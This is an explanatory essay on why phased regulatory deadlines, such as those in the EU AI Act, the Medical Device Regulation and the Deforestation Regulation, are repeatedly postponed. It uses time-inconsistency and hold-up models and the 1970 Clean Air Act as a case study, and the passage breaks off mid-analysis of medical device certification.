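# Why phased regulatory deadlines are repeatedly postponed, and how to make them credible

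## How phased deadlines work and how they are postponed

Laws on products and technology often take effect in stages. The law enters into force within weeks of adoption, but its duties begin to bind companies group by group over several years. The European Union has used this method for medical devices, chemicals and, most recently, artificial intelligence. A simpler version sets one date, years ahead, for everyone. The EU did this with its personal data law, the GDPR, and the United States did it to switch its hospitals and insurers to a new set of medical codes. In several of these cases, legislators postponed the later stages, sometimes twice, and in one case only a week before the deadline.

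The reasons for this, and the possible remedies, are hard to follow without a handful of legal terms that news reports tend to blur.

### The dates in a phased law

*Entry into force* is the day a law becomes part of the legal order. According to the *Joint Practical Guide*, the drafting manual for the EU institutions, most EU laws enter into force on the date given in the text or, if there is none, on the twentieth day after publication in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Companies may not have to change anything on that day. Rules in force already have legal effects but are not necessarily mandatory yet, according to *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?* (2018), published by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA.

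A duty binds firms from its *date of application*. Authorities can usually punish breaches from the same day, but enforcement sometimes starts later. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as large language models) since 2 August 2025. Enforcement of those duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

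The *transition period* is the time between a law's entry into force and its date of application. In EU product law, the term can also mean a longer period, running past the date of application, in which firms may still sell products that met the old rules, known as *legacy products*. For example, the EU regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers blood tests and similar products, began to apply as planned on 26 May 2022, but makers of many older tests may rely on the previous rules until the end of the decade. A law can therefore start on time while most of the market is still under the old rules.

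The effect of a deadline depends heavily on what counts as already being on the market. EU product law normally applies this test to each unit. If a manufacturer sold a blood-pressure monitor to a wholesaler the week before new rules began, the wholesaler may still pass it on to a shop, but the manufacturer may no longer sell an identical monitor from its own warehouse. The legislators chose a wider test for *high-risk AI systems*, which carry the AI Act's strictest duties short of a ban. These are AI in certain listed uses, such as hiring, and AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), one lawful sale before the date of application is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. The provider can keep selling them without new obligations unless it makes a *significant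 change* to the design after that date.

Some laws also set a *sell-off period*, which limits how long distributors have to clear old stock. The EU's Medical Device Regulation originally contained one, and devices still in the supply chain when it ended would have become unsellable. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) recommended deleting the limit so that nobody would have to throw away safe devices that had not yet reached a patient or hospital. Parliament and the Council agreed.

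A *notified body* is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU state designates to check products before firms sell them. A pacemaker manufacturer, for example, needs a notified body's certificate and cannot simply declare that its product meets the rules. A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard whose reference appears in the Official Journal. A firm that follows one is presumed to comply, a benefit that no other kind of guidance under the AI Act can give, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Duties can apply even when there is no harmonised standard, and a firm then has to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" requires and persuade an authority that its answer is right.

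### Why legislators phase duties in

Legislators defer the application of new laws partly because those laws often need institutions that do not exist yet. According to the *Joint Practical Guide*, deferral allows the new bodies to start work at once and the Commission to consult them before adopting detailed measures. Under the AI Act, for example, governments had to designate national authorities by August 2025, a year before most of the rules those authorities enforce were due to apply.

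Phasing also spreads the cost. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation of 2006, requires companies to register the substances they make or import, with deadlines set mainly by volume. Substances in quantities of 1,000 tonnes a year or more came first, in 2010, along with some of the most hazardous ones in smaller quantities. Companies had until 2018 to register substances in quantities of one to 100 tonnes a year. The EU Deforestation Regulation lets firms sell cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood in the EU only if they can show that the goods are deforestation-free and legally produced. It gives micro and small enterprises six months longer to comply than larger ones.

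The remaining reason for staggering deadlines is risk. The AI Act's bans on practices that legislators thought intolerable applied six months after the Act entered into force. When the Commission proposed extra time for older medical devices in 2023, it gave the riskiest ones, such as implants, a year less than the others.

These reasons sometimes favor different orders. The Act classifies high-risk AI systems as among the most dangerous it allows, yet they come last in its timetable. A ban can take effect without standards or certificates, but the high-risk duties depend on both. The last duties in a timetable therefore tend to depend most on other people's work, which makes them the most vulnerable to delays in that work.

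The *Joint Practical Guide* for drafting EU legislation calls for a calendar date, with day, month and year. It advises against making a rule apply only once the Commission has established that some preparatory step is complete, because a reader could not tell from the text when the duty begins. This is sound for legal certainty, but it means that legislators normally guess, years ahead, when standards bodies, certifiers and governments will be ready.

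### Four ways to postpone

An **amending law** is the most formal and visible way to postpone a deadline. In the EU, the Commission proposes the change, and the Parliament and the Council of national ministers must both adopt it. Drafts, positions and votes are mostly public. The process takes months, so the postponement tends to become law just before the old deadline. The regulation that moved the AI Act's high-risk dates entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's general application date of 2 August. The latest postponement of the Deforestation Regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 23 December 2025 (Agencia Tributaria, *Amendments to EUDR Regulation*, 2025), a week before the old date of 30 December.

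Public proposals do not always receive close scrutiny. The Commission issued its 2023 proposal on medical devices without a separate impact assessment or a broad public consultation because it judged that there was no time for either.

A **delegated act** lets the Commission change certain "non-essential" details of a law where the law gives it that power. The Parliament and the Council can only block the result. Under the AI Act, each has three months to object and can extend that by another three. Delegated acts are public, though few people outside the affected industry read them. The AI Act lists the articles under which the Commission may adopt them. Article 113, which sets the dates, is not on the list, so moving the high-risk rules took a full amending law. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is an agency rule. The Department of Health and Human Services used one in 2012 to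 give hospitals and insurers another year before the switch to ICD-10, the tenth revision of the international classification of diseases. Congress added a further year by statute in 2014.

An authority can leave a deadline in place but announce that, for a while, it will not act against firms that miss it, or that it will give them time to comply. This needs no vote in parliament. The announcement may appear in a position paper or a page of questions and answers, where someone who reads only the law would not see it. It also protects firms less than a change in the law would, because the authority can change its mind and a court may disagree with it.

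A legislature can write a similar leniency into the law itself. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a grace period for large and medium companies under the EU's deforestation law, which would have kept the law on its timetable. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Parliament and the Council removed the grace period and postponed the deadline by a year for everyone.

The narrowest way to postpone a deadline is to waive it for one firm's product. Under Article 59 of the Medical Device Regulation, a national authority can allow the sale of a particular device that has not been through the normal assessment, if this is necessary for public health or patient safety. The manufacturer requests the waiver, and outsiders may hear little about it. A large number of waivers could have the same effect as a general postponement, without any debate by legislators.

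A *deferral*, strictly defined, is a formal act that moves a date or lengthens a transition period. Only amending laws and delegated acts qualify. Promises and waivers do not change the date, but they change what happens to a firm that misses it.

All four tools were in use or available for medical devices in the winter of 2022–23. On 1 December 2022 the European Commission adopted two delegated acts postponing the first full re-assessment of the notified bodies, a deadline for the certifiers rather than the manufacturers. On 9 December a committee of national representatives agreed how authorities should treat devices whose old certificates expired before new ones arrived. Article 59 waivers were available throughout. On 6 January 2023 the Commission proposed an amending law because it did not think the authorities' common approach could handle the number of certificates about to expire.

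The proposal also let manufacturers use an informal arrangement with one regulator to qualify for an extension under EU law. A manufacturer whose certificate had lapsed could have the longer transition if it had signed a contract with a notified body before the lapse. Without such a contract, it could still qualify if it had an Article 59 waiver or an order from a national authority to complete the assessment within a set time.

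### Which dates moved

The table gives the dates that legislators or agencies first set and the dates after any amendment. Medical devices and diagnostics have two rows each, because the date of application and the end of the transition for legacy products can change separately.

| Law or duty | Date first set | Date after amendment |
|---|---|---|
| REACH, registration of chemicals | 30 November 2010, 31 May 2013 and 31 May 2018, by volume | Unchanged |
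| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 | Unchanged |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, date of application | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, end of transition for legacy devices | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2027 (higher risk); 31 December 2028 (other) |
| EU diagnostics regulation, date of application | 26 May 2022 | Unchanged |
| EU diagnostics regulation, end of transition for legacy tests | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2027, 2028 or 2029, with the highest risk first |
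| AI Act, high-risk systems in listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| EU Deforestation Regulation, large and medium firms | 30 December 2024 | 30 December 2026 |
| EU Deforestation Regulation, micro and small firms | 30 June 2025 | 30 June 2027 |
| US switch to ICD-10 codes | 1 October 2013 | 1 October 2015 |

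Three of the laws reached their present dates after two postponements. The Deforestation Regulation was postponed by twelve months in December 2024 (Lewis Silkin, 2025), and later by another twelve. The European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments in the implementation* confirms the present dates, though the later one does not apply to small firms that sell timber products already subject to the EU's older timber regulation. For diagnostics, a law of January 2022 staggered the end of the transition between 2025 and 2027, and a 2024 law postponed it again. The American coding switch was first postponed to 1 October 2014.

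Five of the seven laws moved at least one date, but this sample can't show how often phased deadlines slip in general. People write about the medical device rules and the AI Act partly because their dates slipped, and they usually bring up REACH and the GDPR as the famous exceptions. A law whose second stage takes effect on time, with the industry ready and no one complaining, gets few headlines or case studies. To estimate how often deadlines slip, someone would have to count postponements across every phased law from a given period. Cases like these can still show how a postponement comes about.

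### Credible deadlines and kept deadlines

A *credible deadline* is a date that firms expect authorities to enforce, and so prepare for. Firms form this expectation before the date arrives, but nobody can know whether the deadline will be *kept* until the day itself. A legislature may keep to a date that much of the industry spent years expecting it to postpone, leaving those firms unprepared. It may also postpone a date that firms believed in and spent money preparing for, which gives an advantage to competitors that prepared less.

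The start date of the EU Deforestation Regulation seems to have regained credibility before it arrived, despite two postponements. In September 2026, the trade journalist Jon Condon reported in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (2026) that a webinar for Australian exporters appeared to have removed any doubt that the rules would go ahead at the turn of the year. At the end of October, the start date was still 30 December, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). One report about one webinar is weak evidence of what thousands of importers and farmers expect. Still, credibility consists of such expectations, and the official timetable alone cannot show them.

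Credibility also comes in degrees, and one part of a deadline can be credible when another is not. A firm might be nearly certain that a duty will apply from the published date and just as certain that no inspector will check compliance for two years. The deadline is then not credible to that firm, which will plan for the expected inspection date instead of the legal one.

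## Why firms wait and legislators give way

A firm deciding whether to prepare for a deadline has to guess whether legislators will still want to enforce it when it arrives. When legislators pass the law, a strict date has few drawbacks for them and may prompt companies to prepare. A few years later, if much of the industry is still not ready, enforcing the date could close factories or cause shortages in hospitals, and postponing it starts to look like the responsible choice. Firms can anticipate this, and some will spend less on preparing as a result.

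### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out once people have responded to it. The standard account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They call a policy *consistent* if each decision in it is the best one available at the time, given what people have already done and that policymakers will keep choosing in the same way. They show that a consistent policy generally does worse than the best plan made in advance.

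Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper "Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, dams and levees to protect them are worth the money. The government can announce that it will never build the levees, but people have little reason to believe it, because they know what it will want to do when families are living there. So people build the houses, and then the government builds the levees. Legislators are in much the same position when an industry isn't ready for a deadline, except that they grant a deferral instead of building levees.

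The mathematics is short. Let x₁ stand for how much firms prepare in the first period, x₂ for what they do in the second, π₂ for how strictly the government enforces in the second, and S for social welfare. A government that chooses π₂ on the day treats x₁ as settled, and weighs only what happens from then on. A government planning ahead would also count the effect that expected enforcement has on preparation. That adds a term to its calculation:

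(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor is how much firms' preparation responds to expected enforcement. The second factor, in brackets, is how much that preparation is worth to society, both directly and through what firms do later. The two governments make the same choice only if one of these factors is zero, meaning that firms ignore expected enforcement or that their preparation has no value to society. Neither is plausible for a law that has a transition period so that firms can prepare.

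This argument holds even if legislators are strong, farsighted and honest. The policymakers in the model agree on their goal, know what their decisions will do and care about the whole future. Kydland and Prescott admit that it is hard to fault them. But legislators voting on a deferral in 2026 have no reason to consider how firms' expectations of that vote affected what the firms did in 2023. The problem arises even if firms have only a rough idea of how policymakers will respond to conditions.

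Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can tell when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. They suggest that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. A similar delay in EU product law would have blocked the last-minute amendment that moved the AI Act's high-risk dates, but it would also have blocked help for firms that truly could not comply. Kydland and Prescott allow an exception for emergencies, but an industry can often present its own unreadiness as one.

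### Regulatory hold-up

A large firm may be able to influence the government's decision, whereas the people in the flood plain are only predicting it. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) models a regulation that works only if firms first make irreversible investments that lower the cost of complying. A firm may therefore withhold its investment on purpose, so that the rule stays too expensive and the regulator has to drop it. Gersbach and Glazer compare this to the *hold-up problem* in contracts, where a supplier builds a factory to serve a single customer, who can then offer to pay no more than the running costs. With regulation, the government is the exposed party, because its policy depends on investments that only the firms can make.

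*Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) describes the conditions for a hold-up problem more fully. In its model, two competing firms can each pay a fixed sum, K, to cut their emissions to zero. The government then taxes emissions at the rate that is best for society, given how many firms have invested. A high tax would encourage firms to invest, but they have already decided by the time the government sets the rate, and a lower tax does less damage to the market. A hold-up problem exists if society would be better off with both firms investing, and both could afford to, but one of them would gain less than K by investing.

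Their central assumption is that the government can't punish a firm directly for failing to invest, because no court could verify the failure. A firm can always claim that its engineers tried and failed. This is reasonable for research, their example, but less convincing for preparations that leave written evidence, such as a signed contract with a certifier. Legislators sometimes grant extra time only to firms that have such a contract.

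In Dennis Yao's 1988 model, summarised by Puller (2006) in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, the regulator also doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. It wants to force the industry to develop new technology but cannot commit to a standard in advance. When firms choose their investment jointly under these conditions, they invest too little. Finding a cheap way to comply invites a stricter rule, so the industry has a reason not to look very hard, and the regulator can't easily tell whether slow progress is due to a difficult problem or a lack of effort.

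Yao's result depends on the industry acting as a single firm, and Puller drops that assumption. In his model, the regulator sets a standard, competing firms invest in meeting it, the regulator revises the standard based on what they achieved, and the firms then sell their products. A monopolist behaves as Yao predicts. Competitors have another motive, because a firm that can comply cheaply gains from a strict rule that raises its rivals' costs. The regulator can end up with more clean technology than if it had been able to commit to a standard. Puller's examples include Whirlpool, which designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher energy rules.

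Firms that are ready will sometimes defend a deadline, but their support may not be enough if holding the date would drive the others out of the market. Puller notes, for example, that when the US Department of Energy set refrigerator standards in 1998, it feared that a standard only the most efficient manufacturer could meet would raise antitrust concerns.

### What firms learn from a deferral

American carmakers complained about pollution rules and won some delays, but they fitted the controls in the end. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, points out that no firm would ever prepare if governments always gave way to unready firms and firms knew it. He attributes the carmakers' compliance to firms' uncertainty about who will make the decision. The agency in charge of a rule always wants to enforce it, because it answers to the legislators who wrote it.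 The president would prefer to grant relief if firms are unready, but may not have enough control over the agency to do so. Firms estimate the chance that the president can intervene, and revise that estimate after each decision.

The same reasoning applies when firms don't know what kind of legislature they face. In an invented example, preparing for a deadline costs a firm 10, and being unready when authorities enforce it costs 40. The firm prepares if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 1/4, because the expected cost of being unready is then more than 10.

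Firms believe the legislature is either tough, deferring a date 10% of the time, or soft, deferring it 80% of the time. At first, they are 80% sure it is tough. They therefore put the chance that the date holds at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and every firm prepares.

Suppose the legislature now defers. The probability that it is tough and defers is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that it is soft and defers is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The deferral is therefore twice as likely to have come from a soft legislature, so firms' confidence that it is tough falls from 80% to a third. A second deferral cuts it to about 6%.

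| Deferrals so far | Chance that the legislature is tough | Chance that the next date holds | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of preparing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.76 | 30.4 | 10 | Prepare |
| One | 0.33 | 0.43 | 17.3 | 10 | Prepare |
| Two | 0.06 | 0.24 | 9.6 | 10 | Wait |

The first deferral causes most of the damage to the legislature's reputation but doesn't change what firms do. A legislature that checked on the industry afterwards would find everyone still preparing and might conclude that postponing had been harmless. Firms stop preparing only after the second deferral, even though it lowers the odds that the deadline will hold by much less.

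A legislature regains some credibility by keeping a date. If it defers once and then holds the new date, the expected chance that it will hold its next deadline rises to 0.68. If it holds a date after two deferrals, the chance rises only to 0.35. A chance of 0.35 would be enough for firms to start preparing again, but each would already have paid 40 for being unready when the legislature held the date.

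Making it more expensive to be unready may not solve the problem. If it cost 80, the threshold would fall to 1/8 and firms would keep preparing after two deferrals. But Kleit's model shows that the government may also become more willing to grant relief, because what hurts firms on an enforced date, such as rebuilding a product in a hurry, usually hurts the public too. In his numerical examples, firms meet the standard only if they think the president's chance of being able to intervene is below a cutoff. That cutoff falls from 0.545 to 0.426 as late improvements go from costing the same as early ones to costing six times as much, so the rule becomes harder to enforce. It also falls, to as low as 0.15, when the government gives little weight to the future, as it might before an election.

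### Why firms tend to move together

So far, each firm has treated the chance of enforcement as outside its control. But that chance depends on how many firms are ready, because a legislature can easily keep a deadline if only a few unprepared firms will suffer.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an industry has ten firms, and that preparing still costs each firm 10 and being unprepared when the deadline is enforced still costs 40. The deadline has a 5% chance of holding if no firm is ready, and each ready firm adds 8 percentage points. If a firm's nine competitors are all preparing, waiting carries a 77% chance of enforcement and an expected cost of 30.8, so the firm prepares too. If none of them is preparing, waiting has an expected cost of only 2, so the firm waits. "All prepare" and "all wait" are both stable, since no single firm can do better by switching. A firm will wait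 if it expects two or fewer others to be ready, and prepare if it expects three or more.

Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, derives the same pattern for pollution rules. In his model, many identical firms decide whether to invest in cleaner technology, and the regulator then gives each the same emissions allowance, based on the industry's costs. The more firms invest, the smaller the allowance and the more an investment is worth to the next firm, so either all invest or none do. The firms do not conspire, and each is too small to influence the regulator, so an industry can end up unprepared without any firm having tried to obstruct the regulator.

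In this model, letting firms trade their allowances removes the bad outcome. If few firms invest, many need to buy allowances, so the price rises and investing becomes profitable. Gersbach and Glazer also find that tradeable permits can get every firm to invest, even if none end up trading, whereas a tax on emissions may fail. Safety rules have no obvious equivalent, since a manufacturer can't make up for an unsafe insulin pump by buying credits from a competitor.

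Karp's result makes the trap look less inevitable. There are two stable outcomes only if all firms have the same information about the market. If each firm has slightly different private information, only one outcome remains, and it is the one a benevolent planner would choose if trading were not allowed. Real firms do have private information, so "all wait" is better treated as a possibility under the right conditions than as the default forecast.

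### The 1970 Clean Air Act

Much of the inspiration for these models came from the American car industry. In 1970, Congress required that new cars emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) from the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides from 1976. It knew that carmakers lacked the technology. A federal appeals court in Washington wrote in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) that the standards were meant to "force the state of the art". Congress also had reason to distrust the industry, because the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers in 1969, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls.

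Congress did include what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if four conditions were met. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest or public health, the firms had to have made all good faith efforts to meet the limits, and they had to show that effective technology was unavailable. The fourth condition was that a National Academy of Sciences study and other information had not indicated that such technology was available.

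Volvo, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester, a truck manufacturer, applied for a postponement in the spring of 1972. The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, had data on 500 test vehicles from carmakers and their suppliers. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which cars would have to keep meeting them. Ruckelshaus adjusted the figures for fuel quality, wear and other factors, concluded that the firms had not shown the technology was unavailable, and refused their applications.

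In February 1973 the court sent the case back to Ruckelshaus. His second decision, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), summarizes the court's reasoning. The court had weighed the "grave economic consequences" of wrongly refusing a suspension against the environmental harm of wrongly granting one, and thought the first risk was greater. By its account, more than a quarter of the non-farm workforce depended on cars. This is close to the position of Kydland and Prescott's government in the second period, because the industry's state of preparation could no longer be changed and enforcing the date looked worse than moving it.

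Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension on 11 April 1973 but set interim limits. These were stricter in California, where about a tenth of new cars were sold.

| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits, 1975, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
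| Interim limits, 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Limits originally due in 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

He expected the California limits to require a catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust gases, on every new passenger car sold there. Outside California, most models could comply without one. He wanted manufacturers to practice on a small share of their output first, mainly because fitting an unfamiliar device to every car in the country at once was risky. Parts shortages or assembly-line faults could have stopped production.

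Honda developed its CVCC engine and put it into mass production between 1968 and 1972, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, and it polluted less and used less fuel than comparable conventional engines. In EPA durability tests, Honda's car and one from Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda, met the 1975 limits over 50,000 miles. By Puller's logic, these firms stood to gain from strict enforcement. Yet Ruckelshaus noted that nobody at his hearings seriously argued that the industry could meet basic demand in 1975 without building conventional engines in roughly their usual numbers. The limits were achievable, but Honda could not have replaced the American car industry's output within two years.

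Congress postponed the limits again in a 1974 energy law. In 1977 it moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). Breitscheidel and Gersbach treat the 1977 change as a dramatic case of hold-up because it followed industry claims that the standards would shut factories down.

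The record fits the hold-up story only in part. The date slipped by five or six years, and one limit ended up two and a half times as loose as planned. But carmakers also invested heavily. They fitted catalytic converters that controlled two of the pollutants in 1975 and all three in 1981, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Firms that were certain of a further deferral would have had little reason to do this. In the invented example above, they would have given up after the second deferral, but that example leaves out interim limits, which forced carmakers to begin using the new technology even while the final date kept moving.

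The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave compared this law with a Department of Transportation rule requiring airbags or similar automatic protection in front seats by July 1973 and in all seats by July 1974. That rule fared much worse. In a 2002 paper, as reported by Lee and colleagues, they argued that the EPA was more credible because it needed an act of Congress to delay its limits, while the safety agency could delay its own. This explanation is a little too simple, since the EPA could suspend the limits for a year and Congress turned out to be willing to legislate. Still, carmakers had to win a public vote each time they wanted a longer delay. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) argues more generally that the way a government implements such a mandate strongly affects which technologies emerge and spread.

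Lee and colleagues object that this explanation treats the technology as a black box. Gerard and Lave reasoned that the industry had suitable versions of both devices on time, since airbags were available in 1973 and catalytic converters in 1975. Lee and colleagues argue that carmakers can introduce a system before they have mastered it, especially when they have to develop it with their suppliers. In their view, engineering may explain some of the difference between the two rules.

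### Telling unready firms from unwilling ones

Hold-up theory in general is open to the objection that firms often miss deadlines because they can't meet them. A legislature that assumes otherwise will punish firms for something they could not help. Holding the date is a good response to an industry that is bluffing, but it does nothing to speed up a technology that doesn't exist or shorten the queue at an overloaded certifier, like the queues that delayed medical devices.

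Some of the carmakers' unreadiness was real. In early 1972, the National Academy of Sciences found that the technology for the 1975 limits was not yet available, although it thought the larger manufacturers might meet them under certain conditions. For years, the three-way converter was the only device on production cars that could meet the original 1976 limits. According to a U.S. Department of Transportation report, its core technology came mainly from catalyst manufacturers despite heavy investment by the car industry, which makes it less likely that carmakers were withholding a solution.

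A third explanation is that a firm can put off an investment because it doesn't know whether the rule will survive, even if it isn't trying to influence the result. *Waiting on the Courts* (2017) studies American coal plants whose chances of being regulated differed because of a lawsuit. Plants that were less likely to end up regulated were less likely to install scrubbers, an expensive investment that can't be reversed. They bought emissions permits or switched to cleaner coal instead, which kept their options open.

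This study also suggests a way to separate inability from waiting, which is to compare firms that face the same technical problem but different odds of enforcement. If the firms with better odds of escaping enforcement are less ready, expectations explain part of the delay. If all the firms are equally unready, the obstacle probably lies elsewhere. Comparing large firms with small ones could separate hold-up from ordinary caution, because only a firm with a large share of the market can hope that its unreadiness will move the date. If the large firms are further behind despite having more money and engineers, that points to hold-up.

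In Kleit's model, a firm that decides not to comply misses the standard by a wide margin, because a near miss would cause too little hardship to justify relief. Firms that are doing their best should mostly end up close to the standard. A regulator who finds some firms fully compliant and the rest far from it should therefore suspect that the rest chose not to comply. The regulator cannot be certain, because some preparations, such as replacing a production line, are all-or-nothing and would produce the same gap among honest firms.

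Spending is harder to fake than testimony. Contracts with suppliers, orders for machinery and the dates of both show whether a firm was trying before it asked for more time. In his 1972 decision, Ruckelshaus complained that carmakers kept their suppliers at arm's length, and thought this might be slowing progress. A regulator also needs to be able to judge technology for itself. *Establishing the State of the Art*, by the historian Vinsel, describes how the EPA did its own assessments and held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to suspend the limits. Without such work, the regulator has to take the industry's word for what is possible, as Yao described.

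According to a report published by the California Air Resources Board, the car industry typically opposes emission rules as too expensive or technically infeasible, but the effects on car prices have mostly been modest. This record is a good reason to discount the next such complaint. It doesn't show whether earlier complaints were dishonest, because governments usually phased the rules in gradually, and a device that was cheap in 1981 might have been ruinously expensive in 1975.

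## Too few approval bodies: the EU medical device rules

Makers of pacemakers and hip joints could not finish preparing for the EU's 2017 device rules without a certificate from a notified body, whereas the carmakers of the 1970s could start work on cleaner engines whenever they chose. For years there were too few notified bodies to certify the products already on sale. Between 2020 and 2024, legislators postponed dates in the device and diagnostics rules four times. They blamed the pandemic at first, but the shortage of notified bodies seems to explain more of the delay.

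### Why certification became a bottleneck

The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation and its sister regulation on in vitro diagnostics in April 2017, to replace three directives from the 1990s. Several scandals had discredited the old system. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved, harming thousands of women around the world. Some metal hip joints and surgical meshes also proved unsafe. According to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025), regulators had not supervised the notified bodies closely enough, and the quality of the bodies' checks varied widely between countries.

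The new regulations increased the demand for certification while cutting the supply. Manufacturers had to provide more clinical evidence, so notified bodies, which certify devices, had more to review for each product. Some products that manufacturers had previously self-certified, especially diagnostic tests, now needed a notified body. Devices that already had a certificate under the old directives needed a new one. Notified bodies had to be designated under stricter criteria before they could issue any certificates under the new law.

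At the end of 2021, designation took 842 days on average, according to the European Commission. That is more than three quarters of the three years between the regulation's entry into force and its original date of application. Even if a certifier could have applied on the day the regulation entered into force, an average wait would have lasted until September 2019, leaving eight months to certify its clients' devices.

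The European Commission later broke the process into steps. The two longest for device certifiers were the on-site checks of the applicant's plan for correcting faults, with a median of 245 days, and the wait between the expert team's opinion on that plan and the national authority's decision, with a median of 197 days. Both steps depend on the applicant and its own national authority, not on the expert team, which includes people from the Commission and other EU countries. Sending more experts from Brussels would therefore not have removed the longest waits.

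### Four deferrals

| Adopted | Regulation | What it postponed | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2020 | 2020/561 | Date of application for devices, by one year | The pandemic |
| 25 January 2022 | 2022/112 | End of transition for older diagnostic tests, to 2025–2027 | The pandemic |
| 15 March 2023 | 2023/607 | End of transition for older devices, to 2027 or 2028 | Too few certifiers, unprepared manufacturers and a risk of shortages |
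| 13 June 2024 | 2024/1860 | End of transition for older diagnostic tests, to 2027–2029 | A risk of shortages, for similar reasons |

The first deferral came in April 2020, 33 days before the regulation was due to apply. It was meant to let authorities, hospitals and manufacturers concentrate on COVID-19 and keep critical devices in supply, and few people objected. But the industry had been warning about the date since before the pandemic. *Stand der Implementierung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung*, a December 2019 call to action by the trade association MedTech Europe, describes three legal ways to keep a device on the market. A manufacturer could get a new certificate, rely on the transition period or, in an extreme emergency, ask for an EU-wide exemption. The association considered all three barely usable in practice.

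A trade association has an interest in sounding the alarm, but the European Commission confirmed the main point in 2025, when it acknowledged that very few notified bodies had been designated when the regulations took effect. The pandemic then made things worse by disrupting factory audits, clinical studies and supply chains. It is hard to know whether legislators would have kept the 2020 date without the pandemic.

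The EU gave the same official reason for deferring the diagnostics rules in 2022. The transition for older tests would now end in stages, from 26 May 2025 for the highest-risk tests to 26 May 2027 for lower-risk ones. Hospitals that make their own tests got until 2028 to meet some of the conditions.

When the European Commission proposed the third deferral in January 2023, it no longer treated the pandemic as the main cause. It wrote that notified bodies lacked capacity and that many manufacturers, especially small and medium-sized ones, were not ready. COVID-19 and Russia's war against Ukraine had aggravated the problem. Parliament and the Council adopted the extension in about ten weeks, on condition that manufacturers took certain steps towards a new certificate during 2024. Makers of custom-made high-risk implants, often small firms that had never dealt with a notified body, got until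 May 2026 to have their quality systems certified.

The 2024 law gave diagnostics a second extension, eleven months before the first of the staggered dates. The deadline for the highest-risk tests, already moved from 2024 to 2025, was now December 2027. The same law changed the timetable for Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices. In 2017, the European Commission expected Eudamed to be complete and compulsory between 2022 and 2024. According to its evaluation, the Commission later planned to make four of the six modules compulsory in May 2026 and the other two afterwards. The public side of the system was therefore late too, which made it awkward to insist that manufacturers be on time.

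### The arithmetic of January 2023

Data in the 2023 proposal show that the certifiers had fallen behind. EU states had designated 36 notified bodies under the device regulation. Another 26 organisations had applied for designation, but only three were at an advanced stage. Manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for new certificates by October 2022, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990. Certificates issued under the old directives were also due to lapse, 21,376 of them between January 2023 and 26 May 2024.

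In November 2022, the notified bodies estimated that at their current pace they would have issued around 7,000 new certificates by May 2024.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pace that the certifiers expected to keep | (7,000 − 1,990) ÷ 19 months | About 264 certificates a month |
| Pace needed to replace every old certificate by May 2024 | (21,376 − 1,990) ÷ 19 months | About 1,020 a month |
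| Time needed at the expected pace | (21,376 − 1,990) ÷ 264 | About 73 months, until late 2028 |

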